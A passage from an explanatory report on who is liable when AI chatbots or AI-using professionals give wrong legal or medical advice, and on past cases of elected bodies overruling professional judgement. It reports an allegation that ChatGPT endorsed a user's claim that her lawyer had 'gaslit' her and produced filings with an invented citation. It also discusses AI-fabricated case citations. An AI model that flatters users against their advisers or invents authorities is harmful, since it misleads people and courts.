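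| What she can recover | Damages for the lost chance of keeping her home | Probably the same | Possibly nothing |

### A solicitor relied on the chatbot

If a solicitor passed on the chatbot's answer, the tenant has an ordinary negligence claim. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* explains that she must show the solicitor owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a foreseeable loss. She would normally sue the firm, and its insurer would pay. The SRA requires cover of at least £2 million or £3 million per claim, depending on the type of firm. She could instead complain for free to the Legal Ombudsman, which can award up to £50,000. Most American states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, so an American client might win and collect nothing.

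English courts compensate a client for the lost chance of success. The tenant must first prove that, with proper advice, she would probably have filed a defence. The court then estimates how likely that defence would have been to succeed. If it estimates 60%, she recovers about £3,000 (0.6 × £5,000).

Patients face a harsher rule than legal clients. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in diagnosing cancer cut a man's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for the lost chance, because he would probably not have survived that long anyway. If a lawyer's negligence had reduced a client's chance of winning a valuable lawsuit by the same amount, the client could have claimed damages for the lost chance.

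*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) is the fullest English account of who is liable when AI contributes to harm. It is a statement written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It is not binding, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce concludes that an AI system has no legal personality, so the system itself cannot be liable. Hospitals also have a duty to treat patients safely that they cannot pass on to anyone else, so a hospital is likely to be liable for harm its AI causes a patient, even if it was not negligent in using the system. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies this to NHS trusts, so a patient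 has an easier claim against a trust than against an individual doctor.

### Negligence with a model, and without one

The standard of care is the level of skill a court requires of a professional. In England it starts from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants, and the jury found for the hospital. According to Legal Futures' *The evolving standard*, professionals are not negligent under this rule if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their colleagues accepts as proper. *Bolitho v City & Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the colleagues' opinion must withstand logical analysis, so a judge can reject a practice that experts defend if their reasoning is illogical.

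A responsible body of housing solicitors would be very unlikely to accept a chatbot's answer about a court deadline without checking the Act. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports the taskforce's view that a professional who fails to oversee a system's output is likely to be negligent, and that one who uses a new system on client work without investigating it first may be too. A solicitor who had read the Act and reached a defensible but mistaken view of the deadline would be in a much stronger position, whether or not she had also asked a chatbot.

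The standard of care could also change so that working without AI becomes negligent. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a gale off the east coast after missing storm warnings that a working radio receiver would have picked up. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

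*Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984) was a similar case from Hong Kong, where nearly all solicitors completed property sales by handing over the money in return for the other solicitor's promise to send the deeds. One solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council in London found the lender's solicitors negligent even though they had followed the usual practice, because they could easily have avoided an obvious risk.

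Hand later put his reasoning as a formula, under which a precaution is required when its cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose checking a letter of advice with a model takes £15 of a solicitor's time and prevents one serious error in every 100 letters, each of which would cost the client £5,000. The check saves £50 per letter on average, so skipping it looks careless. But if the model's bad suggestions also led the solicitor into a new, equally costly error in every 125 letters, the net saving would fall to £10, less than the £15 the check costs, and she could reasonably do without it.

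English courts do not apply this formula mechanically, and *Bolam* protects a solicitor who works without AI as long as responsible colleagues also do so for good reasons. A duty to use AI will therefore probably arise first where the benefit is obvious. The taskforce gives the example of a solicitor in a large commercial case who never suggests that the client consider an AI tool to review a huge volume of documents. Such a duty seems further off in housing advice, because no trial has shown that housing solicitors make fewer serious errors with AI.

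Professionals may come to worry about both kinds of claim at once. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient whose radiologist had missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. If real jurors react the same way, some doctors will follow the AI against their better judgement to reduce their legal risk. A doctor who records why she rejected the AI's suggestion would at least have something to show the court.

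### Regulators hold the professional responsible

The leading English decision on lawyers' misuse of AI is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In *Ayinde*, a barrister cited cases that did not exist, though she denied that AI was responsible. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor relied on legal research his client had done with AI. Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error* quotes the court's rule that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them professionally.

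The barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt of court. Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025) reports that the judges decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was junior, there were questions about her supervision, and her regulator already had the case. The court also called on those with leadership responsibilities to take practical and effective measures, as O'Mahony notes in *AI in law*.

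The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice published on 17 August, likewise holds solicitors accountable for their work however they prepare it. Relying on an AI's output is no defence to putting false citations before a court. Supervisors who fail to review the work properly may also be breaking the rules. The notice also warns about confidentiality, because a solicitor who pastes a client's letters into a public chatbot may permanently lose the letters' legal protection.

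The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette, and some investigations are continuing. These reports are allegations, and they cover only problems that somebody noticed. Some involve large firms. Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse* says Pinsent Masons reported itself over misleading letters to a court. Solicitors can get into trouble just for signing a document. The Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (2026) describes two English immigration solicitors facing investigation, one who drafted an application with false citations and one who signed a claim form containing some.

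In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. It is more flexible about checking than the SRA's notice, since the amount required depends on the tool and the task. It also accepts that lawyers may one day have to use such tools to do some work competently. In medicine, the UK's General Medical Council and America's Federation of State Medical Boards similarly hold doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI.

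### Mistakes that a professional could not have caught

These rules can make a person answer for errors she had little chance of finding. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs the blame for a machine's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment. A research attorney in Los Angeles with four minutes for a 55-page file cannot read it all, even if her regulator holds her responsible for mistakes.

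The objection is weak for invented citations, which take minutes to look up and feature in most published disciplinary cases. For subtler mistakes, negligence law already gives solicitors some protection, because it requires reasonable care rather than perfection. If a competent solicitor would have missed the error too, the tenant's solicitor was not negligent. The law then avoids unfairness to the solicitor by leaving the tenant to bear the loss.

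A firm picks the software, decides how long staff may spend on each file and keeps the savings, so regulators could convincingly argue that it chose to use the tool and can always refuse. That argument is much less convincing for a trainee who has to check 40 documents before lunch. It would be fairer to discipline individuals for checks they could have made, and to make firms pay for mistakes that get through a system they designed.

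### An authorised AI firm gave the answer

Now suppose the tenant went to a firm like Garfield AI that the SRA had authorised to advise on housing. She has a contract with the firm, which must carry the same insurance as any other. She can complain to the Legal Ombudsman, and the SRA can discipline the firm's solicitors.

An employer is automatically liable for an employee's negligence at work, which lawyers call vicarious liability, but the taskforce says this cannot apply to AI, since AI isn't a person who could be negligent. This makes the tenant's claim harder, because she must show that the firm itself failed to take reasonable care. She would probably win if the court asked whether a competent solicitor would have given her that answer. But the court could instead ask whether the firm had tested and monitored its system properly. If a firm had careful checks and 1% of its answers were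 still seriously wrong, it might then escape liability for those errors.

No English court seems to have chosen between these approaches. Judging the answer is surely the better one, because the firm is selling legal advice. A client who gets a negligent letter from a human solicitor still has a claim even if the solicitor's other 99 letters were good.

After paying the tenant, the firm could try to recover the money from the model's developer, but the developer's contract may cap or exclude its liability. A small firm has little power to negotiate those terms.

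### A general chatbot gave the answer

A tenant who relied on a general chatbot has no solicitor to sue. For purely financial losses, English negligence law usually requires the defendant to have taken on responsibility for the advice, but developers tell users in their terms not to rely on it. The taskforce thinks a business can be liable if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, or implies that the chatbot's statements are correct. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable on similar grounds in 2024. But that chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, whereas ChatGPT does not give information on behalf of the tenant's landlord or the court.

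According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce also thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A claim may still be possible, because developers can foresee that a chatbot will sometimes get the law wrong. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that liability is more likely when a system can do more without human input. A chatbot that filed the tenant's court papers by itself would therefore expose its developer to more risk than one that answered a question. If the tenant pays for the service, she may also have a claim under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires traders to provide services with reasonable care and skill.

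Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect without proof of negligence, which would help users. In Britain it probably doesn't apply to AI software, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers only tangible products, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's summary of the taskforce's statement. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the Act. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, does treat software as a product. It covers injury, property damage and lost data but not purely financial loss, so it could help a patient but not our tenant.

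Even a patient who sues the developer might lose. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Developers can argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information. Patients can respond that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper column, tailors its answer to a particular person's symptoms.

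American courts are now deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI is arguing in another Florida case that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product. A suit over medical advice may test the question more directly. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that dangerous advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

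**Unauthorised practice.** In the best-known case about AI legal advice, the user's opponent sued OpenAI. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024, and her lawyer later told her that she could not reopen it. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT agreed with Dela Torre that the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and that she therefore dismissed him and used the chatbot to produce more than 60 court filings, including one with an invented citation (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*).

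Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 for interfering with the settlement, contributing to an abuse of the court process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. The case was still pending on 9 October.

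Kalish points out that Nippon Life, oddly, relied on an Illinois law aimed at unlicensed individuals instead of the state's newer 1917 law, which bans corporations from providing legal services. Nippon Life could therefore lose because it relied on the older law, and OpenAI would still be exposed to a later claim under the 1917 one.

He also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, since it describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool for people without lawyers but insists that it only predicts words and cannot intend anything. The two positions are compatible, because a legal textbook is useful without having intentions. OpenAI's argument may defeat the claims that depend on knowledge or intent, but it does not answer the charge that the company designed its product badly. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* makes that charge and argues that the dispute is really about product liability. The article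 dismisses OpenAI's October 2025 ban on using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice as a disclaimer that did not change how the system works.

A win for Nippon Life would compensate the insurer, not users. The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026) says the company also wants ChatGPT to stop providing legal services. That would take help away from many people who have no lawyer.

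The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, acted against DoNotPay for misleadingly advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. Under an order finalised in February 2025, the company had to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop claiming that the service matched a human lawyer unless it had evidence. The order concerns advertising, so it might not cover a chatbot that gives the same bad advice without making such claims.

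Several states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has barred AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional, and defendants there can no longer avoid liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025. In early 2026, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would let people sue over chatbots posing as licensed professionals. That right would be of little use to our tenant if the chatbot had told her plainly that it was not a lawyer and then misread the deadline.

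### Four ways to pay for the mistakes

Reformers have suggested several ways to fill these gaps. The proposals differ in who pays and what the payer would have reason to change.

| Proposal | Who pays | What they would do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise liability | The company providing the advice, even if it was careful | Spend on checks that prevent more loss than they cost, or turn away risky cases |
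| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, funded by premiums | Demand error data and audits, and charge careless companies more |
| Compensation fund | All providers, through a levy | Little, unless the levy rises with a provider's error rate |
| Professional duties for AI engineers | The engineers or their employers | Document tests and refuse to approve unsafe releases |

Suppose an AI firm advises 20,000 tenants a year, makes serious errors in 1% of cases, and each error costs a tenant £3,000. Under enterprise liability, the firm would pay £600,000 a year in compensation, or £30 per tenant. If spending another £200,000 on checking would halve the errors, the firm should do so, because it would save £300,000 in compensation. A negligence rule gives a weaker incentive, because the firm can stop adding checks once a court would regard it as careful.

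But applying enterprise liability only to AI could favour worse human advisers. If lawyers made serious errors in 5% of cases, those errors would cost clients an average of £150 each. If only one in ten of the harmed clients proved negligence and won compensation, the lawyers would pay just £15 per client. The AI firm would pay £30 per client, twice as much, while causing a fifth of the harm. Lawmakers could avoid this by making law firms liable on the same terms.

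Compulsory insurance provides money to pay claims. Because a company could not operate without cover, insurers could also insist on file sampling. But one flaw in a model can harm many people at once. If a model gave 2,000 tenants the same wrong deadline and each lost £5,000, the claims would total £10 million. If the insurer could treat them as a single claim under a policy that pays up to £3 million per claim, £7 million would go unpaid.

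A compensation fund could cover that shortfall, and could also pay when a company has gone bankrupt or nobody can trace the cause of an error. New Zealand already compensates patients for injuries caused by treatment without asking them to prove negligence. The SRA's Compensation Fund is a narrower precedent in law, mainly helping people whose solicitor stole their money. If AI developers financed a fund through a flat levy, however, careful developers would subsidise careless ones.

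In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma proposes turning AI engineering into a licensed profession with its own standards and liability for malpractice. An engineer who could lose her licence might refuse to release a model that had failed its tests, and her employer would find it harder to overrule her. But hundreds of people may work on one model, and it would often be unclear whose decision led to the wrong answer our tenant received. None of them could pay £10 million either. Engineers would also set the standard for their own work, and *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a whole trade can set its standard too low.

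For a company that sells legal or medical advice, enterprise liability backed by compulsory insurance looks like the best combination, with a fund for losses above the policy limit. General chatbots are harder, because a law would have to define which conversations count as advice. Telling a particular tenant that her section 21 notice has lapsed should probably count, but explaining what such a notice is probably shouldn't. If the definition were too broad, developers might make their models refuse legal questions, which would hurt people whose only alternative is a search engine.

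## When have elected bodies overruled professional judgement, and what followed?

Elected bodies have often overruled lawyers, doctors and judges, with mixed results. Opening legal work to new providers has produced few recorded complaints, though regulators have not looked very hard for harm. Rules telling professionals what to decide had large effects when they were binding, but the effects faded when professionals could ignore the rules. Most recent laws on AI advice protect the professional's role. Courts made several of the best-known changes, and only some of the judges involved were elected.

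### Parliament takes on the solicitors

Until the Legal Services Act 2007, the Law Society both represented and regulated solicitors. In a 2004 review for the government, Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, recommended independent oversight. In 2006 a government-appointed commissioner fined the Law Society £250,000 for its poor handling of clients' complaints. The case for reform therefore rested on complaints and conflicts of interest, and nobody had measured how often solicitors' advice was wrong.

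The Legal Services Act 2007 set up the Legal Services Board, required most of its members to be non-lawyers, and made the Law Society separate its regulatory work from its representative work. It also let non-lawyers own law firms, a change opponents called "Tesco law", after the supermarket chain. The profession adapted, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority has since licensed more than 1,000 firms with non-lawyer owners or managers.

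Under the Act, the Board can recommend changes to the list of reserved activities, but a minister decides. After the study in which about a fifth of solicitors' and will-writers' wills failed, the Board proposed in 2013 that anyone selling wills should need authorisation, to give consumers more protection. The Lord Chancellor, an elected politician, refused, arguing that less restrictive measures had not been exhausted.

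Lay oversight has not prevented serious failures. When the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in 2023, about £60 million of clients' money was missing. A review for the Legal Services Board found that the Solicitors Regulation Authority had not acted adequately, and the Board began enforcement action against it. Parliament's 2007 reform at least gave a body outside the profession the power to do this, but the enforcement came too late for Axiom Ince's clients.

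### Why American legislatures may lack the power

In most American states, the supreme court governs the practice of law because judges treat doing so as part of their constitutional power. Utah's constitution explicitly gives its Supreme Court this role. If a state legislature licensed a chatbot to advise tenants, the state's supreme court could strike down the law for intruding on the judiciary's power.

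This explains why Utah has two schemes. According to Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director*, the legislature let its AI office temporarily relax laws for AI businesses. The office used this power for Doctronic's prescription renewals, but it probably could not waive the court's rules on who may practise law. The court runs its own programme for legal services.

Voters can overrule a court by amending the state constitution, as Arizona's did in 1962. The state's Supreme Court had ruled in 1961 that estate agents and title companies were practising law when they prepared documents for property sales. Estate agents campaigned for an amendment allowing them to do this work, and voters approved it by more than three to one. Licensed agents in Arizona still have the right to draft the documents for their own sales.

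Texas offers a closer precedent for AI. In January 1999 a federal judge held that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program for writing wills and contracts, was practising law without a licence. Within months the Texas legislature changed the definition of legal practice to exclude software with a clear statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeal court then set aside the ruling. Legislators do not seem to have tested how often the program's wills failed. They also left the courts some power to decide what else counts as practising law, so the exemption might not cover a chatbot that tells a particular tenant her notice is invalid.

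### Utah and Arizona let in new providers

The supreme courts of Utah and Arizona both opened their states' legal markets in August 2020, mainly in response to the number of people who could not afford a lawyer. The justices are appointed, and voters later decide whether to keep them, so their link to the electorate is weak.

Utah created a sandbox in which approved providers can operate under supervision without following some of the usual rules. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that 105 providers had applied by January 2024, 51 were authorised at that point, and together they had delivered 76,216 services. But the sandbox has hardly tested advice without lawyers. Only one provider had won approval in the "high innovation" category, which covers software and non-lawyers working without a lawyer's involvement, and it withdrew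 before launching.

Cornett and colleagues also describe delays, unclear reporting requirements and a long pause in applications. People who helped run the scheme said resistance from parts of the profession had shaped the court's approach. The pilot ends in 2027, when the court must decide what to keep.

Its recorded harm is very low. LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) summarises a Stanford study that counted 20 complaints in Utah up to April 2025, and about one harm for every 5,869 services (0.017%). That rate is more than a thousand times lower than the failure rate of solicitors' wills in the English study. Utah's providers are surely not that much better, because the English figure came from experts who read the wills, while Utah's depends on clients noticing a problem. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form*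 asks clients whether they got an inaccurate legal result, lost rights through bad advice, or bought a service they did not need. Our tenant could have suffered the first two without knowing it.

Arizona's Supreme Court went further on ownership, voting unanimously to abolish the rule against non-lawyers owning law firms and sharing their fees. According to the *Annual Report of the Committee on Alternative Business Structures* (2025), the court granted 51 licences in 2024 and refused none, bringing the total to 114. A team of three ran the programme, with some part-time and outside help. The State Bar took disciplinary action that year against two firms and two of the lawyers responsible for compliance, for problems such as misleading advertising and poor supervision.

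In February 2026 *The Arizona Republic* reported that more than a dozen licensed firms faced accusations of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws. At least half of the firms did business in other states, and some worked like call centres that passed cases on to other lawyers. Several members of the committee that advises the court on licences also earned money by advising applicants. Chief Justice Ann Timmer told the newspaper, when discussing constant monitoring of firms, "We don't have the capacity to do that."

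LawNext points out that the two accounts are compatible, since the Stanford researchers relied on official records, while the reporters interviewed clients and read court files. Natalie Knowlton, one of the researchers, replied that nobody had shown these firms harm clients more often than ordinary law firms do. She is right, but nobody has shown that they don't, either, because neither state checks a random sample of files from both kinds of firm.

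After the investigation, the court's regulators backed rules to restrict the call-centre firms and to require that licensees at least partly benefit people in Arizona. California's legislature had already restricted its state's lawyers from sharing fees with such firms, effective January 2026.

### Professions that police their competitors

A profession that decides who may compete with it has a conflict of interest. Around 2003, beauty salons and shopping-mall kiosks in North Carolina began offering cheap teeth whitening. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, mostly about prices rather than injuries. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the competitors or their suppliers to stop, although state law did not say whitening was dentistry.

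The Federal Trade Commission ruled that this broke competition law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three. A state can exempt its own decisions from competition law, but a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates shares that protection only if the state actively supervises it.

The decision helped providers of legal software. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, cited it that year in a $10.5 million claim against North Carolina's State Bar. The two sides settled, and in 2016 the legislature passed a law that let such companies operate if a local lawyer had reviewed their templates and customers could see the blank form before paying. A bar association that tried to ban AI advice on its own could face a similar claim. A state supreme court is much less exposed to such a claim because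 its own rules generally count as decisions of the state.

### When the courts reset the standard

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State, whose justices are elected, ruled that ophthalmologists' standard practice was inadequate. Barbara Helling had seen two ophthalmologists for years about her contact lenses. By the time they tested the pressure in her eyes, she was 32 and had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. The experts on both sides agreed that doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The court followed *The T.J. Hooper* and held Helling's doctors negligent anyway, because the test was cheap, simple and harmless.

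The court did not work out what routine testing would cost. If a test costs $5, finding one case among 25,000 patients costs $125,000. If the test also wrongly flags 5% of healthy eyes, doctors must investigate about 1,250 people to find the one who is ill. Routine testing could still be worthwhile to save someone's sight, but the case for it is much less obvious than the court suggested.

The following year the Washington legislature tried to restore the profession's standard with a statute requiring patients to prove that a doctor lacked the skill and care "possessed" by others in the profession. An earlier draft had said "practiced". In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the court reasoned that doctors may possess more skill than they normally use, and decided that the statute had not overturned *Helling*. A survey Jerry Wiley published in 1981 suggested that many ophthalmologists had been testing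 younger patients before the *Helling* ruling, so the experts may have misdescribed their profession's practice.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court limited doctors' authority to decide which risks to disclose. Nadine Montgomery, who was small and diabetic, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, partly because she thought most women would then ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. Under earlier case law, which applied *Bolam*, the doctor could defend her silence by showing that responsible colleagues would have said nothing either. The court rejected that approach and awarded £5.25 million. Doctors must now disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant.

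Parliament could have reversed the decision, but the court that made it was unelected. The decision also had support within the profession, since the General Medical Council's guidance already told doctors to discuss such risks. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court limited the change by holding that a doctor need only mention the treatments she considers reasonable, and that *Bolam* still applies to that judgement. A similar division would let a lawyer or a model identify which defences are arguable, while our tenant decides how much risk to take.

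### Doctors' objections to legislated treatment

Doctors have argued that legislators should stay out of individual treatment. In *Legislative Interference with the Patient–Physician Relationship* (2012), Weinberger and colleagues, writing as leaders of five American medical societies, objected to laws that told doctors which tests to perform or what they could discuss, because a statute cannot take account of each patient's circumstances and stays in force when the evidence changes. Patients may also trust a doctor less if they suspect that politicians have dictated what she says. One of the paper's examples was a 2011 Florida law that restricted doctors from asking patients about guns. A federal appeals court struck down most of that law in 2017.

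In the 1970s and early 1980s, more than 20 American states legalised laetrile, a supposed cancer drug made from apricot stones. Doctors thought it was worthless, but legislators treated its popularity with patients as evidence in its favour. When researchers finally tested it on 178 patients, the patients' cancers kept growing, and several patients showed signs of cyanide poisoning.

New York's rules on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seem to have saved lives. In 2012 a 12-year-old boy, Rory Staunton, died of sepsis after a hospital sent him home. The next year the state required all hospitals to adopt protocols for recognising and treating sepsis quickly, and to report their results. Kahn and colleagues (2019) compared New York with four other states, using more than a million hospital admissions. The death rate among adults with sepsis fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York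 and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states. After adjustment, New York's death rate was about three percentage points lower than the researchers would have expected without the rules.

New York's higher starting rate gave its hospitals more room to improve, and the study was not a randomised trial. Still, the rules avoided much of what the medical societies complained about. Hospitals wrote the protocols themselves, so they could revise them without waiting for a new statute, and outsiders could use the reported results to check whether patients were benefiting.

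### Binding rules for sentencing

Elected bodies have also taken some final decisions away from judges. Before 1987, American federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. In a 1974 study, 50 judges read identical case files and chose very different punishments. For one man convicted of extortion, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine.

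Congress responded in 1984 by creating the US Sentencing Commission. The commission studied thousands of past cases and produced a table that set a range of months in prison based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record. Judges had to stay within the range unless a case was unusual. More than 200 judges ruled the system unconstitutional before the Supreme Court upheld it in 1989.

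The guidelines made sentences somewhat more consistent. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) estimated that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 4.9 months to 3.9. But when a binding rule is wrong, every judge has to repeat the mistake. The guidelines followed a law that treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and most of those sentenced for crack were black. The Commission's experts tried to remove the difference in 1995, but Congress blocked the change and kept the ratio until 2010, when it reduced it to 18 to one.

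In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the binding sentencing guidelines advisory, for a reason that had little to do with whether the sentences were right. The jury's findings supported a sentence of up to 21 years and 10 months, but the judge found further facts himself and, as the guidelines required, imposed 30 years. The Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial. Crystal Yang later estimated that the differences between judges had doubled since the ruling. A law that made a model's answer binding could fail in the same way if it denied someone a hearing, however accurate the model was.

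### Advice that judges could ignore

In 2011, amid concern about the cost of prisons, Kentucky's legislature passed a weaker rule for bail. It required judges to consider a score that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or commit another crime. Judges were supposed to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but they could decide otherwise if they gave a reason.

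In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson examined records of more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail, but only slightly more people got out of jail before trial. One likely reason is that many defendants who no longer needed bail money would have raised it anyway. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

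With more defendants released, more also missed court or committed new crimes. After accounting for different trends across the state's regions, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention. Her study compares Kentucky before and after the law without using a similar state as a control, so other changes in 2011 could explain part of the initial jump, though they are less likely to explain the gradual return to old habits.

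The recommendation seems to matter more than the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges received explicit recommendations with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright's results suggest that the recommendation changed the consequences judges could face for certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone against a tool's advice can expect more blame if that person commits a crime.

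In 2017 Kentucky's Supreme Court acted more directly by letting court staff release many low-risk people accused of minor offences without asking a judge first. This solved the problem of judges ignoring the risk score in the least serious cases.

Elsewhere, voters or officials reversed such reforms. California's legislature voted in 2018 to replace money bail with risk assessment, but 56% of voters rejected the law in a 2020 referendum. The bail industry campaigned against it, as did some civil rights groups, which feared that the tools would be biased. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, by Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, argues that such concerns lack scientific evidence.

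### Were the judges right to ignore the algorithm?

Kentucky's judges may have had good reasons for their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges improve bail decisions when they depart from an algorithm's recommendations, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm recommended release or detention, and judges could reject its advice for any reason, which they did in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

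Nobody knows what a detained person would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random, so each saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone whose score was below a given level. For each judge, the researchers plotted the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again against the share of defendants the judge released. They then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everybody. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released.

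Repeating this at different risk levels let them compare each judge with a rule that released the same number of people but chose them by risk score. A judge would therefore look worse only if she picked the wrong people to release, not because she was more lenient than the algorithm.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, or about 750 extra cases among the 31,000 or so people released. When judges departed from the algorithm's advice, 90% did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm had similar amounts of experience to the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to characteristics such as race.

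The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

This is strong evidence against letting every judge reject the algorithm freely, but it is harder to say what should replace that freedom. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably which ones should keep it. An arrest also does not prove that somebody committed a crime, and police may arrest some groups more readily than others. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A solicitor who interviews our tenant has a much better chance than they did of learning information that a model lacks.

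Elections made the judges in one study more cautious but no more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual rate, and misconduct by defendants barely changed.

### Laws that keep the professional in charge

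Legislators have mostly used their power over AI to protect human judgement. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists can still use AI for administration and, with safeguards, for supporting tasks such as keeping records. The law does not cover self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a general chatbot may be able to continue much the same conversation if it does not call it therapy.

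Supporters of the ban pointed to chatbots that had given dangerous advice to vulnerable people. In a trial published earlier that year, however, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults to use Therabot, a purpose-built therapy chatbot, or to wait. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, more than in the waiting group. Because the researchers monitored the conversations for safety and did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, the trial does not show that a chatbot can safely replace one. It does suggest that a ban could hurt people who would otherwise get no treatment.

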